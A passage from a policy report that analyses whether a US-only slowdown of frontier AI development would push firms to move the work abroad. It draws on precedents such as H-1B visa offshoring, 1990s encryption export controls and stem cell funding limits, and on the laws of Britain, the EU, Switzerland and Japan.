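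But Congress might impose the slowdown on a president who didn't want it. Export controls and IEEPA allow the president to act but don't require him to. A president who wanted to stay ahead of China might be glad for American companies to continue in London, and could let them by sending no letters and declaring no emergency. Congress would then have to cover the overseas offices in the law itself, as it did for foreign subsidiaries trading with Iran. The reason for the limit would matter too. If Congress had acted to protect electricity customers and people living near data centres, few officials would care what a team in London was training.

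The government's legal case could also become more awkward. If the government had called frontier AI dangerous wherever anyone built it, it would have to explain why this particular threat came from abroad. A company's lawyers would add that Congress had considered the matter and chosen to limit only work in the United States. The company would probably lose, because IEEPA gives the president such broad powers, but a judge might suspend an order for a few months while the work continued.

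A government that wanted to keep the work from moving abroad would have to impose export controls before the slowdown law passed, or on the same day at the latest. The law might take months to pass, and the firms would follow its progress. In that time they could copy weights abroad, rent foreign chips and move the projects most at risk to their London offices.

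## What did firms do when earlier US rules restricted work at home?

When US rules have made research harder at home, firms have usually moved part of the lost work abroad over a period of years. The best evidence concerns skilled-worker visas, where multinationals hired on average about four people abroad for every ten visas they failed to get. None of these earlier rules stopped American firms from doing a whole kind of research, so they are only partial precedents for a slowdown.

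### Jobs abroad for each visa lost

The H-1B visa lets a US employer hire a foreign graduate for three years, renewable once. Congress caps new visas for private companies. It raised the cap to 195,000 a year in the early 2000s, then let it fall back to 65,000 in 2004. It later added 20,000 for people with advanced degrees.

In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2020), Britta Glennon of the Wharton School examined whether companies responded to such restrictions by hiring similar people abroad. She linked three sets of records. Confidential government surveys of 2,263 US multinationals gave their employment in each country. Applications to the Labor Department showed how many H-1B workers each firm wanted, and petitions to the immigration service showed how many it got.

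She first studied the 2004 cut by comparing firms that had filed many applications per US employee in 2001, and so had a lot to lose, with firms that had filed none. Before the cut, the two groups' foreign workforces grew at similar rates. Afterwards, the heavy users expanded their employment abroad by 27% more, and the gap widened over time. Only the very heaviest users, with at least 1.6 applications per 100 US employees, clearly responded. Anthropic would probably be one of them today, since it had nearly 60 applications approved in the first quarter of 2026 alone, about 1.1 for every 100 people it employed that September.

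Heavy users might have expanded abroad for some other reason, such as the collapse of the technology bubble. Glennon therefore also used the visa lotteries of 2007 and 2008, when firms sent in so many petitions within days that officials drew the winners at random. The multinationals won about half the time, and those that won less often grew faster abroad, adding about 0.42 jobs there for every position they couldn't fill. Congressional Research Service's *Measuring the Impacts of the H-1B Visa Program on Foreign Labor Markets* (2025) gives the same figure in its summary of the study, which Glennon published in *Management Science*. For firms already operating in at least 15 countries, the figure was 0.93 jobs.

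A firm that wanted ten foreign workers but got only five visas would therefore hire about two people abroad and end up with seven. Glennon found no evidence that firms hired more Americans instead, so the average firm did without the other three. She thinks the 0.42 estimate may be too low, partly because it leaves out offices that firms opened in new countries.

Most of the new jobs were in China, India and Canada. Workers from India and China accounted for 85% of H-1B petitions, so offices in those two countries could hire many of the people firms wanted. Canada had looser immigration rules than the United States, so firms could often employ the same Indian and Chinese engineers there that they had hoped to bring to the United States. An AI laboratory could use Britain in the same way, because it is also fairly open to skilled researchers.

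In countries where firms already had operations, the extra jobs were all in research and development. Firms evidently find it easier to add researchers to an existing site than to start a new one. Google and Meta easily meet the 15-country test, but OpenAI and Anthropic have less experience running research in several countries.

A slowdown would give firms a stronger reason to move work abroad than the visa cap did, because a company that lost a visa could carry on the same project in California with one fewer person. But the people firms couldn't hire under the cap were foreigners who might well accept a job in Toronto or Bangalore, while many of the people a firm needed in a slowdown would already have homes and families in California. The new employees in Glennon's study also needed little more than a desk and a computer, and the visa rules didn't restrict what they could do once the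 firm had hired them abroad.

### Did the $100,000 visa fee push AI hiring abroad?

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions, mainly those for workers coming from overseas. Fortune (2025) reported concern that companies would hire abroad instead and cited Glennon's research.

OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have paid the Trump administration's $100,000 H-1B visa fee. *OpenAI and Nvidia CEOs didn't flinch at Trump's $100,000 H-1B visa fee* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI's approved applications more than tripled between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, while Anthropic's rose from about 10 to nearly 60. *Trump's $100K H‑1B Fee Was Meant to Slow Foreign Tech Hiring* (Bodley, 2026) reports that some other highly valued start-ups were also hiring more H-1B workers than before the fee. Even if Anthropic had paid the fee for every approved application, the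 total would have been only about $6 million, a tiny fraction of its spending on compute.

These figures don't rule out an effect from the fee, because they include promotions and transfers, many of which were exempt, and both companies were growing so fast that they would probably have filed more applications anyway. But the companies clearly kept bringing foreigners to the United States. Both also expanded in London during those months, though nobody seems to have linked that to the fee.

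Google would be a better test. Its applications fell steeply, and it is the kind of firm that Glennon found most likely to hire abroad. However, no published figures seem to show whether it hired in London or Zurich instead. DeepMind's share of AI hiring in Europe fell, but its rivals were hiring so quickly that its own hiring could still have grown.

The fee also may not have lasted long enough to change where firms do research. A federal judge in Boston struck it down in June 2026, although a court in Washington had upheld it in another case. In August the administration proposed a new charge of $103,265 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *The Trump administration proposes $103,000 fee for H-1B visas*).

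### Encryption made abroad

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s American companies could develop strong encryption and sell it at home, but they needed a licence to export it, because officials feared that criminals and hostile governments would use it. For years companies could generally export only products with keys of up to 40 bits, which were short enough for an attacker to guess. Foreign customers wanted stronger encryption, so several American companies looked for products that foreigners had developed.

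Officials had foreseen that firms might have encryption developed abroad. From December 1996, the export rules barred US persons from giving foreigners technical assistance, including training, to help them develop strong encryption abroad, unless the government authorised it. The ban, in section 744.9 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2003), also covered American companies' foreign branches. A company could buy a foreign encryption product, but its engineers could not help develop it without authorisation. Teaching cryptography at a university did not by itself break the rule.

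In May 1997 the computer maker Sun Microsystems announced that it would sell encryption software by Elvis+, a Moscow company founded by former Soviet space scientists, in which Sun owned a 10% stake. Elvis+ had worked from a protocol that Sun published two years earlier, and distributors outside the United States would ship the product. The Commerce Department began to investigate whether Sun had helped Elvis+, and the National Security Agency asked for the source code, according to Steptoe's *Sun's Delivery Of Russian Crypto Is Delayed*.

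Sun was still holding the encryption product back in March 1998 (Clark 1998, *Sun Holding Off On Plans to Market Encryption System*). Its lawyers had advised that it didn't need permission, and a Sun vice-president saw signs that the investigators had found nothing wrong. But the US government was a major customer, and Sun wanted to be a "good citizen." The executive in charge of the project left to start a company in Europe with the founder of Elvis+ and much of Elvis+'s development team. The government had delayed the sale for months without proving or publicly alleging a violation.

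The security company Network Associates went further that month. It had published the source code of its encryption program, PGP, which constitutional free speech protections allowed. A Swiss firm, cnlab Software, used the code to build an equivalent product, which Network Associates' European subsidiary licensed for sale, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Network Associates Crafts Overseas Deal to Sell Encryption*. Network Associates told the Commerce Department about the deal and insisted it had given cnlab no technical help, Tech Monitor reported. Stewart Baker, an encryption lawyer, told The Independent that the strategy was "risky, but not plainly illegal."

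RSA Data Security, a Californian encryption company, came closest to moving work to an overseas office. It set up a subsidiary in Brisbane in January 1999 and hired two cryptographers, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, who had already written a free encryption toolkit. American Banker reported that RSA negotiated with the Commerce Department for months. The subsidiary could sell encryption of any strength without a special licence, but its products could not contain American technology, and RSA's American employees could not work on them.

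That condition would be much harder for an AI laboratory to meet. Two skilled programmers with ordinary computers could write a good encryption product. If the US government imposed the same condition on OpenAI's London office, the researchers there would need thousands of chips and would have to start without the company's weights or code, or advice from colleagues in San Francisco.

The government's aim was also different from that of an AI slowdown. It wanted to keep American encryption from foreigners, and an Australian product written by Australians involved no export from the United States. A government that thought frontier AI was dangerous would have much less reason to approve similar work abroad.

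Many other companies made deals with foreign suppliers. A committee that advised the government on encryption exports reported in September 1998 that the controls had helped German, Swiss, Canadian, Russian and Israeli firms build their skills. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues reprinted this report in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999) and counted 805 encryption products from outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. The count doesn't show how much of the growth the controls caused, because the internet was also creating demand. The survey also wasn't neutral, because two of its five authors worked for Network Associates.

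In December 1999 the government licensed Network Associates to export PGP to most countries (Weil 1999, *U.S. allows PGP crypto exports*). It relaxed the rules for the whole industry the following month. Companies exporting unrestricted source code could then also help foreigners who were working with it (Federal Register 2000). The firms that had gone abroad needed their workarounds for less than three years.

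### Stem cells and federal money

In 1998 scientists first isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into almost any cell in the body. Obtaining them meant destroying embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on these cells, but only on lines (self-renewing cultures) that already existed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research*, 21 lines qualified. Scientists could still use newer lines with non-federal money.

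Roger Pedersen, a leading stem cell researcher in San Francisco, announced in July 2001 that he was moving to Cambridge, England. Federal funding was already in doubt then, a month before Bush's decision. It isn't clear how many others left, but there doesn't seem to have been a mass departure. Those who stayed had other sources of money, particularly after California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004.

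*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimates that US stem cell research output fell 35 to 40% below what would have been expected without the limit on federal funding. ITIF (2012) cites this figure as the effect of a ban, but the limit was only partial, which makes the decline more striking.

Furman and his co-authors found that output recovered after 2003, thanks to researchers at elite American institutions and those who worked with foreign partners. Scientists seem to have been much more willing to collaborate across borders than to emigrate. An AI firm could do the same by giving colleagues in London a larger part of a joint project.

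Bush objected to the work itself, whoever did it, so his motive was closer to that of a safety-minded slowdown than the motives behind the visa and encryption rules were. But his policy restricted only federal money, so a scientist with a private grant could continue in the US and had little reason to leave. The work also didn't need scarce machines, although laboratories often had to buy duplicate equipment to avoid using federally funded microscopes and incubators on the newer stem cell lines. The scientists were mostly academics, and their universities had no overseas subsidiaries that could take over their projects.

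### What AI firms threatened and what they did

In May 2023 Sam Altman said in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the European Union's planned AI Act, but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI announced an office in Dublin that September and later added others in the EU. The Act became law in 2024, and OpenAI signed the Act's voluntary code of practice in 2025. Altman had threatened to withdraw a service, which would have been much easier than moving a laboratory.

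California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and allowed the state to sue them in some cases. In August 2024, OpenAI argued that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. The bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, replied that it would apply to any company doing business in the state, so a company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, so no company had to decide whether to leave because of it.

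A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all kept their headquarters in California. This is only weak evidence that the warnings that SB 1047 would drive firms out of the state were empty, because SB 53 costs much less to comply with.

Meta did carry out a smaller threat. In July 2024 it said it would withhold its upcoming models for images and text from the EU because the rules there were too unpredictable, and its licence for the models it released that September excluded companies based in the EU. It kept its research laboratory in Paris. A company can withhold a product, and later restore it, by changing a licence, so it may do that long before it moves any researchers.

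CCIA, a computer industry association to which Sun belonged, predicted in *Sun’s Crypto Deal With Russian Company is Clear Evidence* (1997) that many American companies would have to go abroad for encryption. The prediction was broadly right, since many did make foreign deals, but Sun still hadn't shipped its encryption product ten months later. Even a company's sincere announcements are therefore a poor guide to how quickly it will act.

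### How much lost work would firms replace?

| Restriction | Did it follow the firm abroad? | Did the work need scarce equipment? | What did the government want? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-1B cap and fee | No | Usually not | To protect American workers |
| Encryption export controls | Yes, through American staff, branches and technology | No | To keep strong encryption from foreigners |
| Stem cell funding limits | Only through federal money | Some duplicate laboratory equipment | To avoid paying for research that encouraged the destruction of embryos |
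| EU AI Act and SB 1047 | Yes, if the firm did business there | Yes | To make AI safer, without stopping the work |
| US-only slowdown | Depends on the law | Yes, for large training runs | Probably to delay the work itself |

The invented firm from the start of this report did 80 of its 100 units of frontier work in the United States and lost 40 of those 80. If it replaced none of the lost work, its total would fall by 40%. If it replaced 0.42 units abroad for each unit lost, the lower of Glennon's ratios, its total would fall by 23%. At the higher ratio, 0.93, it would fall by only about 3%.

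The higher ratio seems implausible for a slowdown. It measures jobs, and a new employee in London may produce much less than an experienced one in California, especially with fewer chips. Firms in Glennon's study also had years to hire. Reassigning projects to existing London staff would be quicker than hiring, but they would have to drop a project for each one they took on.

If the law did not restrict the overseas offices, a reasonable guess is that they would replace about 40% of the lost experiments within two or three years. The share would probably be lower in the first year, and it would also be lower for large training runs, because few of the firms have enough chips abroad. If the government instead imposed the condition it set for RSA's Australian subsidiary, the offices could probably replace almost none of the experiments at first, because nearly everything they work on contains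 American technology.

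## Would the host governments take the work or restrict it too?

Britain, France, Switzerland and Japan don't limit the training of frontier models, so they could take in extra work during a US-only slowdown without changing their policies. Britain matters most because most of the overseas research staff are there. Its government wants more AI research but depends on American models, chips and intelligence. If the US government made these conditional on stopping the work in London, Britain would probably comply.

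### What came of Britain's offer to Anthropic?

After the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in early 2026, British officials tried to attract more of the company's business. Their proposals ranged from a larger London office to a dual listing, which would put Anthropic's shares on the London stock exchange as well as an American one. One person who knew the proposals called a dual listing "the dream," according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*. Shah (2026) reported in *Britain woos Anthropic expansion after US defence clash, FT says* that Prime Minister Keir Starmer's office supported the effort and that officials would put the plans to Dario Amodei on his visit in late May. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, also wrote to Amodei inviting the company to expand there.

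Anthropic took a bigger London office that spring, but the government's offer probably wasn't the main reason. The company was already hiring there, and OpenAI, which had no dispute with the Pentagon, also expanded in London. Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced a London listing, and the reported proposals did not include moving its frontier training or its legal home to Britain.

Britain also had little money to offer. In March the government announced a £40 million (about $53 million) state-backed AI laboratory, after officials realised that the country had no competitor to the top American companies. That is a little over one per cent of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on research compute in 2025.

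Andy Burnham has since replaced Starmer as prime minister and may be less keen on American firms. At a UK Parliament hearing, the committee's chair cited a Financial Times report that Burnham's team was worried about a "US-centric model" of AI. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, avoided predicting how policy would change.

### Why did Reynolds reject a law to slow AI?

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models." PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI Bill* complained that the government had produced neither the bill nor a consultation on it.

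In September 2026 UK ministers still seemed open to new rules. A government spokesperson said existing laws might not always be enough, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that the government was considering "the full range of potential interventions." Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, wrote that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go.

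Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, was firmer in a BBC interview on 6 December. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that he opposed a law to slow or regulate frontier AI because Britain might then lose access to the most advanced models. He opposed compulsory independent testing before release for the same reason. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying that removing the risks was "not as easy" as passing a law.

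He was answering several demands. On the same programme, Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, called for a pause in AI training. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, had just said that testing before release should become normal. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Parliament's joint committee on human rights wanted a single AI regulator with a basis in law, and that Byrne wanted dedicated safety legislation. Of these demands, only Tallinn's pause would clearly have stopped a training run by London staff.

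Reynolds also argued that no single country could pass such a law, because the most advanced models come first from the United States and later from China. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) similarly notes that most leading developers are headquartered outside British jurisdiction. This objection is weaker against a law on the overseas offices, because Britain can make rules for people working in London even if it can't easily control what Google does in California. If the United States had already limited its own laboratories, a British limit would also cover a much larger share of the remaining frontier work.

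It is unclear how many models Britain would lose if it passed a law. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, firms delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. The EU has a broad AI law and Britain doesn't, so the gap of four percentage points suggests that Reynolds may be too pessimistic. But the delayed or withheld models could be the most valuable ones, and firms may accept more regulation to reach the EU's much larger market than they would to reach Britain's.

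### What would the October amendment do?

The government has nevertheless asked Parliament for some new powers over AI developers, through an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Bill would update the security duties of essential services and of the data centres and IT companies that support them. It began in the Commons in November 2025 and passed its third reading there in June 2026 (UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2025).

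In October, UK ministers announced a set of AI security plans that included changes to legislation (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). On 19 October, they tabled an amendment to a Bill then in the House of Lords. The amendment's stated purpose is to help the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

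Smith writes that the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies, test their systems, require developers to test their own models and impose sanctions on companies that refuse. It could apply to developers anywhere in the world. If an energy company or data centre used a model, the model and its developer could come under the Bill as a critical supplier. This would include developers of models with publicly available weights.

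Whether the Bill covers a developer therefore depends on who uses its model. If a British energy company relied on Claude, ministers could perhaps demand tests from Anthropic in San Francisco. A new model that only a London research team could use would supply no essential service, so the amendment probably wouldn't cover it. Inspectors might learn about that model while examining the firm's released products, but a power to order tests is much weaker than a power to stop a training run.

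This may also be how the government reconciles the amendment with Reynolds's opposition to compulsory testing. He rejected a duty to submit every frontier model for testing before release, while the amendment concerns the security of particular British services.

Smith criticises ministers for introducing such broad powers at the last stage when Parliament could easily change them. This complaint about procedure is fair, but the government plans secondary legislation and a consultation with industry, so it has yet to settle much of what the powers would mean in practice.

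The Bill was not law when Reynolds spoke. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take up the Commons' response on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

Some members of Parliament wanted stronger powers. Alex Sobel proposed emergency powers for cases in which an AI system in a data centre helped to compromise important computer systems (UK Parliament, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, 2026). *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that peers called for an AI "kill switch" in September. Even these proposals seem aimed at dangerous systems in use, not at slowing research.

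The business committee's report, published on 18 November, a month after ministers tabled their amendment, went further. It listed ten gaps in British policy, including weak controls on training and on models that firms use internally, and the lack of any power to halt a model's deployment. The AI Security Institute currently relies on companies' agreement for access to new models.

Other British laws don't fill these gaps. For example, the National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block takeovers of AI companies, but a firm can give its London staff another project without any change of ownership.

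### What would Britain lose by defying Washington?

Britain has more to gain from using frontier models than from hosting the people who build them. The business committee cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, though that is the top of a range of forecasts and covers all AI. By comparison, DeepMind's British company sold £1.33 billion of research to the rest of Alphabet in 2024. Hosting researchers has other benefits, such as attracting start-ups, but a minister who had to choose between hosting them and keeping access to the models would have a strong reason to choose access.

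Security officials would have a similar reason. According to Constantin, the AI Security Institute found that two OpenAI tools had passed its hardest hacking test in five hours. The institute can warn British organisations about such abilities only if it gets the models. Constantin cites a Guardian report that officials fear the institute could lose early access to American tools even if Britain only set up a new regulator. An AI dispute could also damage Britain's intelligence sharing with the United States through the Five Eyes alliance, whose other members are Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

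But Britain could lose access to US models even if it keeps its own rules light. In June it lost access to two Anthropic models, although it had passed no law to slow AI, and the US government refused its request for an exemption.

The government says it wants a "sovereign capability" based on British firms, but that will take years. In June the Commons rejected, by 255 votes to 77, a proposal to require a strategy for reducing reliance on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). MPs may have objected to the legal duty rather than the aim, but the vote doesn't suggest much urgency.

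In December 2026, Reynolds's argument about access was a reason not to limit AI, because American firms might withhold their models from a country with strict rules. In a US-only slowdown, if the United States wanted other countries to follow its limit, the same argument would therefore be a reason to copy it. The ban in S. 4214 on chip exports to countries without comparable laws is one way Congress could apply that pressure.

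Britain and France have defied American rules on overseas subsidiaries before. In June 1982 President Ronald Reagan extended sanctions on a Soviet gas pipeline to foreign subsidiaries of US companies and to foreign firms using US technology. Britain used the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 to order several companies to honour their contracts. France gave a similar order to the French subsidiary of the American firm Dresser, and the subsidiary then shipped its compressors. The United States penalised the subsidiary but lifted the pipeline sanctions that November.

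A British minister could try the same against a slowdown law, by forbidding OpenAI's British company to obey it. But Dresser's compressors were already in France, while OpenAI's London staff need new money, code and computing time from their parent company every month. A British order could protect them from the penalty for working, but it couldn't make OpenAI in San Francisco keep sending those things.

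### Would a US slowdown make Britain a better place to build?

Dacombe (2026), in *America's AI backlash won't help Britain*, thinks Britain shouldn't count on benefiting from US restrictions on data centres and AI. She was responding to speculation after the US midterm elections that newly elected Democrats would impose such restrictions and that Britain would benefit.

Dacombe first argues that American politicians may do less than their campaigns suggested. Amy Acton, who won Ohio's governorship, wants data centres to pay all their own costs, use union labour and avoid undeveloped land, but she has not proposed a complete ban. Only New York State has stopped issuing permits for new very large data centres. Dacombe also argues that even if some states regulate too much, there is almost no chance that all 50 will become less competitive than Britain.

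Dacombe's argument is convincing for a patchwork of state laws, because a company that can't build in New York can go to Texas more easily than to the north of England, where the grid may not be ready for years. But a federal limit could apply in all 50 states at once, and then moving to another state wouldn't help. Her argument also concerns data centres much more than research staff, who can use computers in other countries. It gives good reason to doubt that Britain would gain the chips, but the research could still move there.

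### What do EU rules mean for Paris?

The EU AI Act mainly regulates models that firms put on the EU market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. Meta could therefore do a very large training run in Paris without approval under the Act, though copyright and data protection law would still apply.

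The exclusion gives less freedom to a firm that plans to sell the model in the EU. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses a "systemic risk," meaning it could cause serious large-scale harm. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. According to the Act's preamble, firms plan their compute use in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will reach the threshold. Developers must also assess and reduce risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use.

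These duties depend on where a model is sold, so a model trained in California and sold in France faces the same requirements as one trained in Paris. They therefore give a firm little reason to avoid its Paris office. A firm that trained a model there but used it only for its own research, or released it only outside the EU, would probably escape most of these duties.

The Act gave the Commission power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned other parts of the Act, such as the rules for high-risk uses like recruitment, which they would have delayed. They would not have limited training.

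France would probably want the work. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of planned private investment in AI in France. The country has plenty of nuclear power and a strong group of AI researchers, some of them from Meta's laboratory. But a French government might prefer that scarce chips and researchers go to Mistral, a French company, rather than to an American firm avoiding its own country's rules.

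### What do Switzerland and Japan require?

Switzerland has no general AI law. In February 2025 its government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to change Swiss law only where the convention required it. It planned to publish a draft of these changes for consultation by the end of 2026. The convention mostly concerns public authorities and generally leaves out research on systems not yet available for use.

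Anthropic's Zurich staff could develop Claude without a Swiss AI licence, although data protection law would apply if they trained it on personal information. The EU AI Act would apply only if Anthropic sold the model in the EU or people there used its output. Immigration law might be a bigger obstacle to a large transfer of staff, because Switzerland sets annual quotas for workers from outside Europe.

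Japan's law is openly meant to encourage AI. Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. The Act created a headquarters under the prime minister to set national policy, and the cabinet adopted the first national plan in December 2025. Companies must try to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate harmful uses and give advice. The Act imposes no fines and does not require companies to get approval for training.

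Japanese copyright law also generally allows companies to copy works for AI training, unless this would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. So American firms face unusually permissive rules in Tokyo, but OpenAI and Anthropic employ few known researchers there.

Switzerland and Japan are both vulnerable to American pressure. The United States put a 39% tariff on most Swiss goods in August 2025 and agreed to cut it to 15% that November, after Swiss companies promised large investments in America. Japan relies on the United States for its defence. In 2023 it restricted exports of chipmaking equipment after the US government asked it to join American controls against China, although some Japanese manufacturers lost sales as a result.

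### What could a host government do?

A host could welcome the work by offering visas, subsidies or electricity to firms that wanted to do more research there. Britain's approach to Anthropic and Japan's AI law show that governments want AI companies. But Britain made its offer when the US government was trying to remove one company from military systems, not to stop research. An offer that deliberately undermined a US law would be far more provocative and could prompt Washington to order the parent companies to withdraw.

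**Staying neutral** would be much easier. The host would keep its existing laws, and firms would decide how much work to give their staff there. A minister in London could truthfully say that Britain had done nothing to attract the work. The rules in all four countries support this choice, and so does Reynolds's opposition to new legislation. Neutrality would be especially likely if Congress imposed the slowdown on a president who didn't want it, because he might not ask other governments to help enforce it.

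A host that shared Washington's concerns could **match the limit**. If a serious accident had caused the slowdown, British voters might be as alarmed as American ones, and Tallinn's call for a pause would have more support. Britain also plans to push for international AI rules when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. But legislation takes time. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was still not law after more than a year, and the EU took over three years to get its AI Act from proposal into force. A minister could ask the firms for a voluntary pause much sooner. OpenAI, Google and Nvidia agreed in December 2026 to voluntary principles that King Charles presented, although agreeing to principles is much easier than stopping a training run.

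The host could also **trade cooperation for access**. Britain might ask the London offices not to start runs above the American threshold, and in return get guaranteed access to existing models, early testing for the AI Security Institute and a steady supply of chips. Japan's decision on chipmaking equipment is the best precedent for an ally limiting valuable work at America's request. This would be easier for Britain than it was for Japan, because Britain would mostly be giving up research that had not yet arrived. But the refusal to exempt Britain in June suggests it might not get much in return.

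Britain would probably stay neutral at first, then bargain if Washington pressed it. The talks could take months, and the London staff could meanwhile keep working with whatever their parent companies were still allowed to give them. But the US government could order the parent companies to cut off their London offices before the talks ended.
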